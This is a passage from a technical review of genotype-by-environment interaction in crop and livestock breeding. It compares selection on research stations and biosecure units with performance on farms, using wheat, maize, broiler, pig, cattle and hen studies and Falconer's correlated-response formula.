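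The strongest field evidence for conventional breeding comes from comparisons of old and new varieties. In *Breeding improves wheat productivity under contrasting agrochemical input levels*, Voss-Fels, Stahl and colleagues (2019) compared winter wheats grown in western Europe over about 50 years. According to the data set published by Voss-Fels (2019), the main experiment covered 191 varieties at three input levels: high nitrogen with fungicide, high nitrogen without fungicide, and low nitrogen without fungicide. The newer varieties did better at every level, and the University of Queensland (2019) reports that they also did better with less water.

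In these results, modern varieties beat older ones even without heavy inputs, contrary to common belief. Voss-Fels and colleagues found that breeders had accumulated gene variants that improve disease resistance and nutrient use as well as yield. Many of these must be shared genes in the earlier model's sense, because they help with and without inputs.

A later German experiment supports part of this explanation. Zetzsche, Friedt and Ordon (2020), in *Breeding progress for pathogen resistance is a second major driver for yield*, tested winter wheats from several decades with different amounts of nitrogen and fungicide. Resistance had improved significantly over time, though at different rates for different diseases. Nitrogen fertiliser made the plants more susceptible to several of the diseases, so a well-fertilised plot without fungicide is a good place to find resistant lines.

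In Zimbabwe, low-yielding trial sites were no better than high-yielding ones at predicting results at other low-yielding sites. *Genetic trends in the Zimbabwe's national maize breeding program over two decades* divided trials at an average yield of 3 tonnes per hectare and compared how well each group predicted the next stage of testing. The two groups predicted it equally well, and the hybrids chosen in each performed equally well afterwards. The comparison covered an average of only 19 hybrids from one year to the next, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Breeders had also discarded many candidates before this stage, which may have removed lines suited only to poor conditions.

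### Beating the old variety

The European wheat results and the Ethiopian barley prediction can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. The wheat results compare new varieties with old ones, while the barley prediction compares two ways of selecting.

Suppose that direct selection on unfertilised land would add 50 kg per hectare in each round of breeding. After ten rounds it would have added 500 kg. At the Ethiopian efficiency of 77%, selection on fertilised land would have added 385 kg. In a side-by-side trial on a poor farm, the new variety would beat the old one by a wide margin, and nothing in the trial would reveal the missing 115 kg. Even at an efficiency of 15%, the lowest in the French wheat, the new variety would still be 75 kg ahead. (This assumes that heritability and r stay constant, which they rarely do for so long.)

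The wheat trials therefore show that breeding under high inputs has not made varieties worse on low inputs. They included no varieties from a low-input programme, so they can't show whether direct selection under low inputs would have done much better. European breeders also don't select only under high inputs. The German company described earlier, for example, tests its later lines without fungicide, so some of the progress in unsprayed plots may be a direct response to selection under those conditions.

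A European wheat plot with less nitrogen and no fungicide is still a far richer environment than an unfertilised barley plot at Holetta. Ceccarelli and Simmonds's claims mainly concern poor land like that at Holetta, so the European results are weak evidence against them.

### Poor plots on stations and real farms

Nearly all the correlations so far come from plots that researchers managed. A low-nitrogen plot on a station reproduces one difference between station and farm, but the crop usually still gets timely sowing, careful weeding and even land. *Comparing the reliability of maize variety data from on-farm trials and experimental stations* notes that stations also sow and harvest small plots with special machinery, but that no one has directly tested whether this matters. Werner, Zaman-Allah and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating genetic gain through early-stage on-farm sparse testing*,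 expect a low correlation between yields on stations and on African smallholdings because of weeds, mixed cropping and low fertiliser use on the smallholdings, but they give no measured value.

Even in harsh climates, trials can give crops easier conditions than farms do. *Index- and Pareto-based multi-trait selection identifies dual-purpose sorghum and pearl millet cultivars* describes station trials in arid parts of Saudi Arabia, where the researchers gave the crops extra water and, at one site, put up nets to keep birds off the grain. They recommend testing the cultivars on rain-fed farms next to see whether the rankings hold.

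The clearest direct comparison comes from South Australia, where D. G. Pederson and A. J. Rathjen found in 1981 that high-yielding wheat trials on stations predicted farm performance less well than lower-yielding trials on farms did. Ceccarelli cites this work and a 1997 study by M. Cooper and colleagues, and says that in Australia the genetic correlations between stations and farms were low compared with those between farm trials. The correlations between farm trials matter because farms also differ from one another. If a trial on one farm predicted performance on another no better than a station trial did, moving the trials to farms would not raise r.

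A more recent test, with better statistics, comes from oilseed rape in Germany. Schmidt (2019), in *Estimating heritability in plant breeding programs*, compares eight years of official station trials with trials on farms, using the 23 hybrids that appeared in both. The station trials had small replicated plots, while the farms grew each hybrid in a single large strip, usually at more locations.

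A single strip on a farm was about as precise as a single plot on a station. This undermines the main argument for stations, at least for varieties with enough seed to fill a strip. Yield differences between hybrids also depended on the type of trial, so yield estimates from one type were not comparable with those from the other. Schmidt and his colleagues suggested that part of this interaction came from a difference between semi-dwarf and long-stemmed hybrids. If that was the main cause, breeders could still trust station rankings within each height group and correct for the difference between the groups.

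The German maize study measured how consistently six varieties ranked from year to year at each of four farms and two stations in a region with sandy soils. For dry matter yield, the most and least consistent sites were both farms. For starch and some other measures of quality, most of the farms were more consistent than either station. Six varieties are too few to estimate r, and rankings can be consistent at one site yet differ from those at every other site. But the results show that farms vary so much in quality as trial sites that a breeder should choose them carefully.

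### How much of the yield gap comes from ranking?

Station yields are often far above farm yields, and people sometimes cite the gap as evidence that breeders are selecting the wrong varieties. *Climate, Weather, and Ecology in Evaluation of High Latitude Spring Wheat Breeding Sites and Germplasm* reports that from 2019 to 2024, spring wheat yields at breeding institutions in western Siberia and the Urals were 78% to 136% higher than in the surrounding regions. The station average was 2.72 tonnes per hectare at Omsk and 3.15 at Chelyabinsk, which implies farm yields of about 1.5 and 1.3 tonnes.

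Average yields can differ between research stations and farms even if the varieties rank the same in both, so a breeder has to grow the same varieties in both places, as in the oilseed rape trials, to find out whether the ranking changes.

The Siberian study contains another sign that some stations do not represent farm conditions. At Kurgan, good years at the station tended to be good years on farms too, with a correlation of 0.84. At Omsk and Tyumen the correlation was negative. These correlations compare seasons rather than varieties, and they cover only six seasons. But a breeder at Omsk who favours varieties that thrive in the station's good years may be selecting ones suited to weather that does not help farmers.

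Changes in the gap over time are also hard to interpret. In Germany, official trials of twelve crops from 1983 to 2012 showed a considerable and widening gap between trial yields and farm yields. A carry-over below 1 would widen the gap, since each new variety would gain more in trials than on farms. The gap would also widen if farmers cut back on fertiliser or kept growing older varieties after better ones had appeared.

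The Ethiopian barley allows a rough comparison of the two causes. Fully fertilised plots yielded 2,390 kg per hectare more than unfertilised plots, all of it due to nutrients. If the genetic standard deviation on the poor plots was 20% of the average yield there, it was about 130 kg. A breeder who kept the best fifth of the lines would then raise yield on poor plots by about 157 kg if they selected on poor plots, and by about 121 kg if they selected on fertilised ones. Selecting in the wrong environment would therefore gain 36 kg less in that round, which is 1.5% of the yield gap but nearly 6% of the crop for a farmer who harvests 640 kg from the hectare.

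## Livestock selected in breeding units and kept on commercial farms

A barley breeder can sow a line on a poor farm and keep clean seed of it at the station, but a livestock breeder has only one copy of each animal, which may bring disease back from a commercial farm. Companies therefore keep their breeding stock in *biosecure* units, which are closed to outside animals and strictly protected against infection. Chu, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2019), in *Use of genomic information to exploit genotype-by-environment interactions for body weight*, note that an infection in a chicken breeding unit could endanger the breeding stock and spread to production farms around the world. Purebred flocks at large companies are typically free of salmonella, avian influenza and Newcastle disease, which remain chronic problems in many commercial flocks.

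To supply commercial farms, pig companies multiply and cross the descendants of their purebred animals, as the broiler breeders described earlier do. Cattle breeders can send semen instead. Artificial insemination accounted for over 62% of recorded births in the South American beef herds studied in *Multi-trait GWAS of reaction norm parameters reveals environment-responsive loci influencing reproductive performance* (Mota, Arikawa and colleagues, 2026). A bull can therefore have daughters in many environments at once, which helps breeders estimate r.

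### Broilers

Researchers usually estimate the genetic correlation (r) between broiler body weight in biosecure and commercial-like conditions at 0.46 to 0.69. Both ends of that range come from a 2012 study by Kapell, Hill and colleagues, *Genetic parameters of foot-pad dermatitis and body weight in purebred broiler lines*, which used records of 910,737 birds from four Aviagen lines. The company reared selection candidates in a biosecure environment in southern Scotland and their full and half-siblings in housing meant to resemble commercial conditions. This housing was warmer, the feed contained less protein, and staff left half the old litter in place between flocks instead of replacing all of it. The birds had slightly more room than in the biosecure housing, so the comparison does not include the effect of heavier crowding.

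The last column of the table is calculated from the published heritabilities, assuming that the company selects birds on their own weight and with the same intensity in either place.

| Line | Weight at 5 weeks, biosecure (g) | Weight at 5 weeks, commercial-like (g) | r | CR/R in commercial-like housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,373 | 1,804 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| B | 2,040 | 1,511 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
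| C | 1,951 | 1,576 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| D | 1,740 | 1,416 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The standard errors of r are 0.03 to 0.04, far smaller than in most of the crop studies. Line B is 89 g heavier than line C in the biosecure housing but 65 g lighter in the other. The heavier the line, the lower its r. This fits the earlier model in which long selection in one environment uses up the variation in shared genes, but four lines would fall into that order by chance one time in 24.

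Data from a second company, Cobb-Vantress, give similar values. Chu and colleagues estimated r at 0.48 to 0.54 for weights at five and six weeks. De Hollander, Breen and colleagues (2023) found 0.59 ± 0.04 in later generations of the same populations (*Selective genotyping strategies for a sib test scheme*).

Two other studies reported values of about 0.75, one in slow-growing broilers and one in indigenous chickens kept at a breeding station and in villages. Chu and colleagues suspect that these values are slightly too high, because the data sets were small and the analyses did not account for a mother's lasting effect on her offspring, for instance through egg size. Full siblings share that effect wherever they live, so leaving it out can make their resemblance look more genetic than it is. But neither population had been bred for the fastest growth, so part of the difference may be real.

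None of the company studies measured birds on a customer's farm. Kapell and colleagues say that recording relatives under commercial conditions is not logistically feasible in broiler breeding, which is why Aviagen imitates those conditions. The birds were also purebred, whereas farmers raise crosses of several lines. If crossing changes which genes affect growth, the correlation between a candidate's merit in the breeding unit and its descendants' growth on farms could be lower than 0.46 to 0.69.

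A poor correlation for one trait doesn't imply a poor one for others. Aviagen also recorded foot-pad dermatitis, which causes painful foot ulcers and is made worse by wet litter. Severe cases affected 3% to 9% of birds in the biosecure housing and 35% to 70% in the commercial-like housing, yet r was 0.78 to 0.82 in all four lines. Selecting against the condition in clean housing should therefore reduce it elsewhere. Too few birds in clean housing had the condition for differences between birds to show, so from April 2010 the company topped up the litter with fewer wood shavings.

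### How much of the broiler's gain reaches the farm

The Cobb figures imply that farmers receive much more than half of the improvement, even though r is near 0.5, because the genetic differences between birds are larger in commercial housing. For males at five weeks, the genetic standard deviation was about 102 g in the biosecure environment and 158 g in the commercial one. With an r of 0.535, the carry-over is 0.535 × 158/102 = 0.83.

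Suppose the company breeds from the heaviest fifth of the males and females, judged on their own weight in the biosecure unit. Heritability there was 0.274, so selection would raise the weight of male offspring by 75 g in the unit and 62 g in commercial housing. Commercial birds are lighter, so the gain is about 3.5% of body weight in both places, and a farmer comparing this year's chicks with last year's would see no problem.

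Selection in commercial housing, where heritability was 0.358, would have added 132 g. The farmer gets less than half of that possible improvement, and as with wheat, comparing new stock with old cannot show this shortfall. The company cannot choose parents from the commercial birds because its own rules prevent them from returning to the breeding unit. Instead, it has to use records from the candidates' relatives in commercial housing. Chu, Alemu and colleagues (2018) simulated this approach in *Benefits of testing in both bio-secure and production environments*.

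### The 0.8 rule

Livestock breeders often treat an r below 0.8 as a reason to act. Many credit the figure to Alan Robertson, who suggested it in 1959 as a sign that an interaction was biologically important. Sae-Lim, Komen and Kause describe the threshold the same way in *Bias and precision of estimates of genotype-by-environment interaction*. It is therefore a convention about what counts as a large interaction and is not based on a calculation of costs.

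In 2005, H. A. Mulder and P. Bijma calculated the genetic gain from different dairy breeding schemes. According to Kapell and colleagues, Mulder and Bijma concluded that recording relatives in the production environment minimizes the loss of gain if r is below 0.8. De Hollander and colleagues cite the same work for the advice to record families in both environments. *Impact of a high-fibre diet on genetic parameters of production traits* (Déru, Bouquet and colleagues, 2020) cites it as a reason to redesign the whole breeding scheme.

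Recording relatives costs much less than running a separate programme for each environment. Its main drawback in broilers is that birds sent to commercial housing are no longer candidates for selection, which lowers selection intensity. Running two programmes divides all the candidates between them. *Genomic selection improves the possibility of applying multiple breeding programs* (2019) uses the term *break-even correlation* for the value of r at which one joint programme and two separate ones give the same gain.

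In *Optimization of dairy cattle breeding programs for different environment*, Mulder found that with more intense selection, separate programmes were best for r up to 0.70 to 0.80. They were less suitable if one environment had less than 10% to 20% of the total importance. The result was very sensitive to selection intensity but depended little on heritability or the number of progeny per bull. For r from 0.5 to 1, the strategies differed by 2% to 12% in average gain, so a breeder near the threshold loses little gain by choosing the wrong strategy.

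The 0.8 rule is safest where breeders can judge candidates about equally well in both environments. Dairy bulls with many daughters meet this condition. With 100 daughters, the earlier progeny-test formula gives an accuracy of 0.92 if heritability is 0.2 and 0.96 if it is 0.4, so heritability has little effect and the outcome depends on r.

For animals judged on their own performance, the rule can mislead in either direction. With an r of 0.7 and heritabilities of 0.5 in the breeding unit and 0.2 on the farm, CR/R is 1.11, so selection in the unit is better even though r is below 0.8. With an r of 0.85 and heritabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, CR/R is 0.60, so selection on the farm is better. Falconer's ratio uses both r and heritability, and a breeder who has estimates of both has little reason to prefer a threshold on r alone.

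### Pigs on cheaper feed

When cereals are expensive, pig farmers replace some of them with fibrous by-products, a milder version of the husk Falconer fed to his mice. Déru and colleagues tested whether this changes which pigs are best. They worked at a *central test station*, which rears young animals from several breeding farms together so that differences in husbandry between the farms don't obscure genetic differences. The station took in pairs of brothers at three weeks old and later gave one of each pair a conventional diet and the other a high-fibre diet with about 15% less energy per kilogram. The analysis used 880 pigs on the conventional diet and 783 on the high-fibre diet.

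The pigs on the conventional diet grew 6% faster, but the ranking seems to have changed little. Estimates of r ranged from 0.80 ± 0.13 to 0.99. For growth rate, two measures of feed efficiency, backfat and lean meat, r was significantly above 0.8. For the remaining traits, the data were compatible with both 0.8 and 0.99, so it is unclear whether the rule of thumb applied. Déru and colleagues concluded that such feed does not require breeders to change their selection schemes.

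That conclusion applies to little beyond a change of feed. All the pigs lived at one station under the same management, and about 15% were excluded from the analysis because illness or injury had spoiled their tests. A farmer has to bear the cost of such pigs. To find out how well performance at a central station predicts performance on farms, breeders need records from related animals in both places, kept under the usual housing, health conditions and care of each.

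### Sows before, during and after an outbreak

Disease can change a farm's environment even when the housing and feed stay the same. De Oliveira, Dunkelberger and colleagues (2025), in *Genetics of reproductive performance across Porcine Reproductive and Respiratory Syndrome (PRRS) outbreak*, used records of about 13,600 purebred and 11,300 crossbred sows from four farms that multiply breeding stock, three in the United States and one in Spain. Each farm had one outbreak of PRRS, a viral disease that causes abortions, stillbirths and weak piglets.

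The researchers identified the outbreaks from the litter records. An outbreak began when at least three traits, such as stillbirths and piglets born alive, were significantly worse than usual for at least three weeks in a row. By this definition, the outbreaks lasted between 99 and 162 days. The researchers also excluded the four weeks before and after each outbreak, when infected and recovered sows may have been present together.

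They then treated each trait before, during and after the outbreak as three correlated traits. Estimates of r ranged from 0.09 to 0.99, with most above 0.3, and were generally highest between the periods before and after the outbreak. Selecting sows for large healthy litters in normal times should therefore also help during an outbreak, though often much less than selecting on outbreak records would.

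The lowest values deserve little weight on their own, because the range covers ten traits and several pairs of periods, and a sow had on average only 1.04 recorded litters during an outbreak. The finding that genetic variance was highest during the outbreak for most traits has better support. Hammond wanted good conditions because they let animals show their differences, but here the disease revealed differences between sows that good conditions had partly hidden.

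### Beef cattle that change rank

Most of the evidence for strong interactions in cattle comes from beef breeds that live in widely varying conditions. Researchers in Brazil have studied the Nellore, a humped breed that farmers mostly keep on tropical pasture. They fit a reaction norm with a level and a slope to each animal, and calculate r between any two points on the range of environments.

Silva Neto, Mota and colleagues (2023), in *Genotype-by-environment interactions for feed efficiency traits in Nellore cattle*, analysed 12,958 animals in 158 feeding trials. They ordered the trials by how fast the cattle grew, from about 0.7 to 1.9 kg a day. For feed intake, r averaged 0.83 across the range but fell to 0.26 between the poorest and richest conditions. For *residual feed intake*, which is how much more or less an animal eats than its weight and growth predict, the figures were 0.81 and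 0.22. Only 6 of the 15 best sires for feed intake in the poorest conditions were also among the 15 best in the richest.

The correlation r varies at least as much for fertility. Mota and colleagues had more than 200,000 records of whether heifers calved early and nearly 300,000 of whether they calved again the next season, and r ranged from 0.15 to 0.98. The low values come from comparing very different environments, up to three standard deviations below and above the average. If environments follow a normal distribution, only about one in 740 is that far out on each side. The estimates also assume that the reaction norm is a straight line, and r at the extremes depends heavily on that assumption. Most breeders would learn more from the correlation between their own herd's conditions and those of their customers.

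de Paula Freitas, Santana Júnior and colleagues (2021), in *Different selection practices affect the environmental sensitivity of beef cattle*, compared three Nellore lines that had been separate since 1980. Between the worst and best conditions, r was 0.78 to 0.98 for weight but close to zero for the time heifers took to calve for the first time. The estimates for calving are imprecise, since each line had fewer than 1,000 heifers with records.

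Long-term results from the same herd give mixed support for the Jinks-Connolly rule. Breeders selected two of the lines for high weight and tested the young bulls on unlimited feed, which under the rule should increase sensitivity to the environment. One of those lines became more responsive than the line kept at average weight. The other, which had also taken in outside sires, showed only a modest response.

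### Dairy cows and the weight given to each trait

Berry (2026), in *The ideal dairy cow for pasture-based systems*, reviews the differences between dairy cows kept at pasture and indoors. He concludes that marked changes of rank on individual traits are generally limited, but that the best cow overall can still differ between the two systems, partly because of changes of scale. This agrees reasonably well with the 310 cattle estimates described earlier, which were almost never negative. Feed intake is an exception, with notably weak genetic correlations between confined and grazing cows.

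Berry's other reason is that farmers value different traits. On many pasture farms, all the cows have to calve within a few weeks in spring so that their need for feed matches grass growth. Farmers often cull a cow that fails to conceive in time, however much milk she gives. Indoor herds can calve all year, so a late pregnancy matters less.

Suppose one bull's daughters score 40 points for milk and −10 for fertility, and another's score 20 and 10. An indoor farm that gives fertility half the weight of milk would rate the bulls 35 and 25. A pasture farm that gives fertility twice the weight of milk would rate them 20 and 40. The ranking reverses even though each daughter would perform the same on either farm (r = 1 for both traits). A breeder can correct this by calculating a separate index for each kind of farm from the same records, without testing more animals.

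The beef and dairy findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. The most striking beef results concern fertility and feed intake at the extremes of a wide range, and r for weight stayed high in the Nellore lines. Berry's general statement concerns single traits in two common farming systems.

### When too few daughters reorder the bulls

Studies often report both r and how much the ranking of sires differs between environments. Breeders rank sires by *estimated breeding values*, which predict an animal's additive genetic value from records of the animal and its relatives. If a bull has only a few daughters in each environment, much of his position in both rankings is due to chance.

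Suppose breeders evaluate each bull separately in two environments, using n daughters in each. The expected correlation between the two evaluations is r × n/(n + a), where a = (4 − h²)/h² as before. The table assumes a heritability of 0.3 in both environments.

| Daughters per bull in each environment | Expected correlation if r = 1 | Expected correlation if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
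| 20 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

With five daughters in each place, the bulls would seem to change rank drastically even if their true order were identical. Among the French pigs, the rankings of 29 sires on the two diets had a correlation of 0.72, which looks like a substantial interaction but could also come from imprecise estimates. Each ranking came from a separate analysis, and sires needed a *reliability* (the squared accuracy of an estimate) of only 0.35 to be included. If the average reliability was around 0.7, the correlation would be about 0.72 with no true change of rank. For the sows, the correlations between rankings in different phases were below 0.50 for most traits, but these are weak evidence too, because the animals needed an accuracy of only 0.40 in each phase.

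In the beef studies, small families may have made some sire rankings look too stable. Silva Neto and colleagues ranked 50 sires with as few as five progeny at each level of the environment, but they estimated each sire's level and slope together from all his progeny. When there is little information about a sire's slope, this kind of analysis pulls the slope towards the average, which makes his estimated values in different environments more alike. For feed intake, the rank correlation between the poorest and best conditions was 0.55, well above the estimated r of 0.26. Mota and colleagues plotted reaction norms for 90 sires with 150 progeny on average, a much firmer basis for comparing individual bulls.

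Estimates of r correct for this kind of error but can themselves be biased. In *Effects of data structure on the estimation of covariance functions*, Calus, Bijma and Veerkamp found that small herds, non-random use of sires and poor genetic links between herds distorted the results, and that their estimates of r were too high. Poor data can therefore exaggerate or conceal a change of rank, depending on the analysis.

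### Hens selected by the cage

In all these studies, breeders judged animals on their own records or those of their relatives. But a hen in a shared cage also affects the others, as a tall wheat plant shades its neighbours. She may peck them, sometimes fatally, or keep them from the feed. A trial of hens in separate cages measures how well each one lays, but not how she would affect her cage-mates.

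Suppose a gene adds ten eggs a year to a hen's own output but makes her so aggressive that she reduces each cage mate's output by two. In single cages, carriers lay more, so the breeder selects them. Once every hen in a cage of nine carries the gene, each lays ten more eggs because of her own copy and sixteen fewer because of her eight cage mates. The cage then produces fewer eggs than before, even though selection raised output in the single cages used for testing.

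Selecting individual hens in shared cages does not solve the problem, because an aggressive hen can still outperform the companions she harms. In 1982, William Muir of Purdue University began an experiment in group selection with White Leghorn hens. He housed each sire's daughters together in a multi-bird cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on its combined performance. A family whose members injured one another therefore performed poorly, even if the survivors laid well.

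In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), Muir reported that annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to about 9% by the fourth. That was about the same as in an unselected line kept one hen to a cage, where hens could not attack each other. Yearly output rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed, mostly because far more hens survived the year.

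The fall in mortality was measured across generations kept in different years, so better conditions may have contributed to it. The unselected hens lived in single cages, so their mortality can't be used to estimate how mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection. The experiment also had no parallel line selected on the performance of individual hens, which would have allowed a direct measurement of the advantage of selecting by cage. Still, a fall from two-thirds of the birds to fewer than a tenth is hard to attribute to husbandry alone.

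## How breeders make the trial predict the farm

Muir's hens improved after he tested them in shared cages instead of alone. This made the trial more like the farm and so raised r in Falconer's formula, CR in T = iS hS r σAT. Breeders can also raise the heritability of the trial or the intensity of selection. But plots, cages and money are limited, so raising one of these three quantities often lowers another.

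### Choosing and weighting trial sites

A crop variety will meet wet seasons and dry ones, rich soils and poor ones, so the obvious remedy is to run trials in the same mixture of conditions. Cooper, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the breeder’s equation to take aim at the target population*, wrote this mixture into the breeder's equation:

gain in the target population = i × a × r × σAT

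Here a is how accurately the trials measure genetic merit under trial conditions, and r is the genetic correlation between average performance in the trials and average performance in the target population of environments. This is Falconer's equation with a set of trials replacing S, all the farms and future seasons replacing T, and a replacing h. The ordinary breeder's equation assumes that r is 1.

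Cooper and colleagues focused mainly on *genomic prediction*, which estimates a candidate's genetic value from its DNA and the performance of candidates that breeders have already tested. Research on these methods has concentrated on raising accuracy within the trials (a) and has rarely measured r. If a is 0.8 and r is 0.5, the accuracy for farms is only 0.4.

Suppose 40% of the farm seasons in a region are wet and 60% are dry, but a breeder has eight trials in wet conditions and two in dry ones. Variety A beats variety B by 0.6 tonnes per hectare in the wet trials and loses by 0.5 in the dry ones. Averaged over the ten trials, A leads by 0.38 tonnes per hectare. If the breeder instead weights the wet and dry results by how common those conditions are on farms, B leads by 0.06.

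The drawback is that two dry trials now determine 60% of the result, which doubles the error variance of the average. The table below assumes that genetic differences are equally large in wet and dry conditions, the genetic correlation between the two is 0.2, and a single trial has a heritability of 0.2.

| Plan | r with the target | h of the average | Accuracy for the target (r × h) |
|---|---|---|---|
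| 8 wet and 2 dry trials, plain average | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 8 wet and 2 dry trials, weighted | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 4 wet and 6 dry trials, plain average | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Weighting doesn't help here, because h falls by as much as r rises. Moving four trials to dry conditions does help, and it requires no extra plots. To plan the move, the breeder needs many years of weather and yield records to know how often each kind of season occurs.

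Matching the mixture is also not enough if the trials reproduce a condition badly. Cooper and colleagues examined 15 wheat genotypes from north-eastern Australia in 53 environments. Of these, 27 were trials at a few locations, where breeders had varied irrigation and nitrogen to imitate the region's range of water supply. The other 26 sampled the region itself, over more places and years. Mild water shortage accounted for 41% of the trial environments and 31% of the regional ones, with severe shortage in the rest. The genetic correlation between the two averages was 0.70. (With 15 genotypes, its standard error is at least 0.14.)

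They then recalculated r for every mixture of mild and severe shortage, in steps of 10%, and got values from 0.90 down to −0.07. The values were high when mild shortage was more common than severe shortage in both the trials and the region. Trials with mild shortage predicted the region's yields under mild shortage well, but trials with severe shortage didn't predict its yields under severe shortage at all. Cooper and colleagues attributed this failure partly to other stresses that accompanied drought in the region but were missing from the trials. Severe shortage occurred in 69% of the regional environments, so the trials predicted yields worst in the most common conditions.

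### Managed stress

Those Australian trials used *managed stress*, in which breeders create a shortage by withholding irrigation or fertiliser. This lets them test plants under drought every year without waiting for a natural one. They hope to raise r while keeping the even land and careful husbandry that make heritability high.

CIMMYT began a maize breeding programme for southern Africa in 1997. *Breeding for improved abiotic stress tolerance in maize adapted to southern Africa* (Bänziger, Setimela and colleagues, 2006) describes how the programme selected simultaneously in Zimbabwe under low nitrogen, managed drought, and good husbandry with high rainfall. Between 2000 and 2002, 36 to 65 trials across eastern and southern Africa compared 41 of the resulting hybrids with 42 from private seed companies.

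The CIMMYT hybrids did better at every yield level. Their estimated advantage was 40% (about 0.4 tonnes) where yields were 1 tonne per hectare and 2.5% (about 0.25 tonnes) where they were 10 tonnes, so it changed much less in weight than as a percentage. Both estimates come from a straight line fitted across all the trials, but the observed differences were largest at yields between 2 and 5 tonnes.

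The comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from selecting under stress, because the two groups of hybrids had different breeders and probably different parents. The private companies may also have been breeding for farmers with better land. A stricter test would have included a second population from the same parents, selected under good conditions only.

Weber, Melchinger and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of managed-stress screening of elite maize hybrids under drought and low-N*, used 704 trials from 2001 to 2009 to compare how well the three kinds of trial predict performance under the unplanned stresses that farmers face. To represent those stresses, they took well-fertilised rainy-season trials that had yielded less than 3 tonnes per hectare and in which late-flowering hybrids had little or no advantage. The genetic correlation with these stressed trials was 0.9 for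 low-nitrogen trials and 0.8 for trials in good conditions.

Heritability was highest in good conditions and lowest under unplanned stress, so selecting in good conditions or at low nitrogen improved performance under unplanned stress more efficiently than selecting under that stress itself. If the genetic correlation between good conditions and unplanned stress is 0.8 and selection intensity is equal, selecting in good conditions is more efficient only when heritability there is more than 1.56 times that under unplanned stress. Selecting under managed drought was less efficient for unplanned stress than selecting in good conditions or at low nitrogen. For land short of nitrogen, selecting at low nitrogen was best.

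*Genetic gains in early maturing maize hybrids*, which covers CIMMYT hybrids from 2000 to 2018, also found that yields under managed drought correlated poorly with yields in other conditions. It found the same for low nitrogen, which conflicts with the correlation of 0.9 that Weber and colleagues estimated. Yields still rose under all the conditions tested, by 118 kg per hectare a year in good conditions, 63 at low nitrogen, 61 under unplanned stress and 46 under managed drought. Managed drought trials were therefore part of a successful programme, but may have contributed little to its success.

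Gains on farms have been smaller than the 40% figure. In eastern Africa, *On-farm performance and farmers’ participatory assessment of new stress-tolerant maize hybrids* reports that three new CIMMYT hybrids beat the best commercial one both on farms yielding less than 3 tonnes per hectare and on those yielding more, with a larger advantage on the lower-yielding farms. These were the top three of their group, so part of their lead was probably luck, although the commercial hybrid was also the best of its kind. Earlier CIMMYT hybrids beat popular commercial ones on farms by 4% to 19%, and by 20% in the severe drought and heat of the 2015–16 season in southern Africa.

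### A few lines on each of hundreds of farms

Breeders can move early selection onto farms instead of imitating farm conditions at a station. Werner and colleagues propose this for Africa, where smallholders south of the Sahara typically apply less than 18 kg of fertiliser per hectare, about a fifth of the South Asian rate. They say that in most crop programmes run by national institutes and by CGIAR, the research partnership that includes CIMMYT, most of the selection pressure, often over 90%, comes from a few well-managed stations.

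Suppose a station tests 1,000 lines and keeps 50, with a heritability of 0.45 and an r of 0.6 between station and farms. It would keep only about nine of the 50 lines that would do best on farms. Later farm trials, however good, could not recover the other 41. Simmonds made the same objection to testing only finished varieties on poor land.

No smallholder has room for 1,000 lines, so Werner and colleagues would give each farmer only three to five. Suppose a breeder has 500 lines and 400 farms. The breeder first reads each line's DNA at many points, called markers, and calculates how similar each pair of lines is. These similarities form the *genomic relationship matrix*. The breeder also groups the region's farms by features such as size, wealth and the sex of the person who manages the plot, and recruits hosts from every group. Each host receives four lines, sows one small plot of each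 and tends them as usual.

After harvest, a statistical model compares the lines within each farm, so that good soil or extra fertiliser does not favour the lines that happened to grow there. Most pairs of lines never share a farm, but the model can compare them through their relatives. If line A outyields B on one farm, C outyields D on another, and B and C are sisters, that is some evidence that A is better than D, though weaker than if B and C were the same line.

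Hundreds of farms provide many such connections. Each line has only 3.2 plots on average, but a gene variant that half the lines carry is present in about 800 of the 1,600 plots. In effect, the model estimates how much yield goes with each variant, then adds up the estimates for each line to predict its average yield across the target population of environments. The breeder ranks the lines by these predictions. Werner and colleagues do not expect reliable predictions for individual farms, though separate predictions for a few broad groups, such as irrigated and rain-fed land, may be possible.

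r should rise more than the other quantities in the formula. Heritability is likely to be lower in farm plots than in station plots, but information from relatives makes up for some of the difference. Using fewer plots per line also leaves room for more lines, which raises selection intensity, and breeders could choose parents earlier.

Testing lines on farms takes a lot of work, because someone has to train collaborators and check data from hundreds of remote plots. Most unselected lines will be mediocre, so Werner and colleagues say that hosts must give informed consent and should receive compensation for lost harvest. The researchers would keep stations for traits that are easier to test under controlled conditions, such as resistance to a disease that the breeder can introduce to every plot.

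The paper was a proposal with no trial results, and the evidence since is still mostly indirect. *Early stage sparse testing can increase selection accuracy and genetic gain* (2025) reports that in simulations, spreading related lines thinly over many sites raised accuracy with the same testing resources. *Genotype Performance Estimation in Targeted Production Environments by Using Sparse Genomic Prediction* used records of 941 wheat lines and found that thin testing could cut costs significantly without losing much accuracy. Data from smallholders' plots may be noisier than those wheat records.

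Pilot projects have begun in maize and beans. In Tanzania, the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Genomic Selection Project* (2024) started with 93 on-farm plots and three bean lines per farmer. More than 80% of the seed germinated, but heavy rain and animals then damaged the crops. Host farmers needed at least four years' experience with beans and spare land. These requirements are sensible but exclude beginners and people with very little land. The statistical model nevertheless treats the hosts as a random sample of all farms.

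Kwesiga, Nyakunga and colleagues (2026), in *Extension-led early-generation testing for faster, demand-driven bean breeding in East Africa*, describe larger trials, with 426 bean genotypes at 309 farm sites in 2024 and 2025 and another 575 in 503 fields in 2026. Each farm grew three genotypes, so each genotype had between two and three plots on average. The project has shown that early testing on this scale is feasible. They are evaluating the costs, the agreement between farm and station results and any improvement in accuracy, but give no figures yet.

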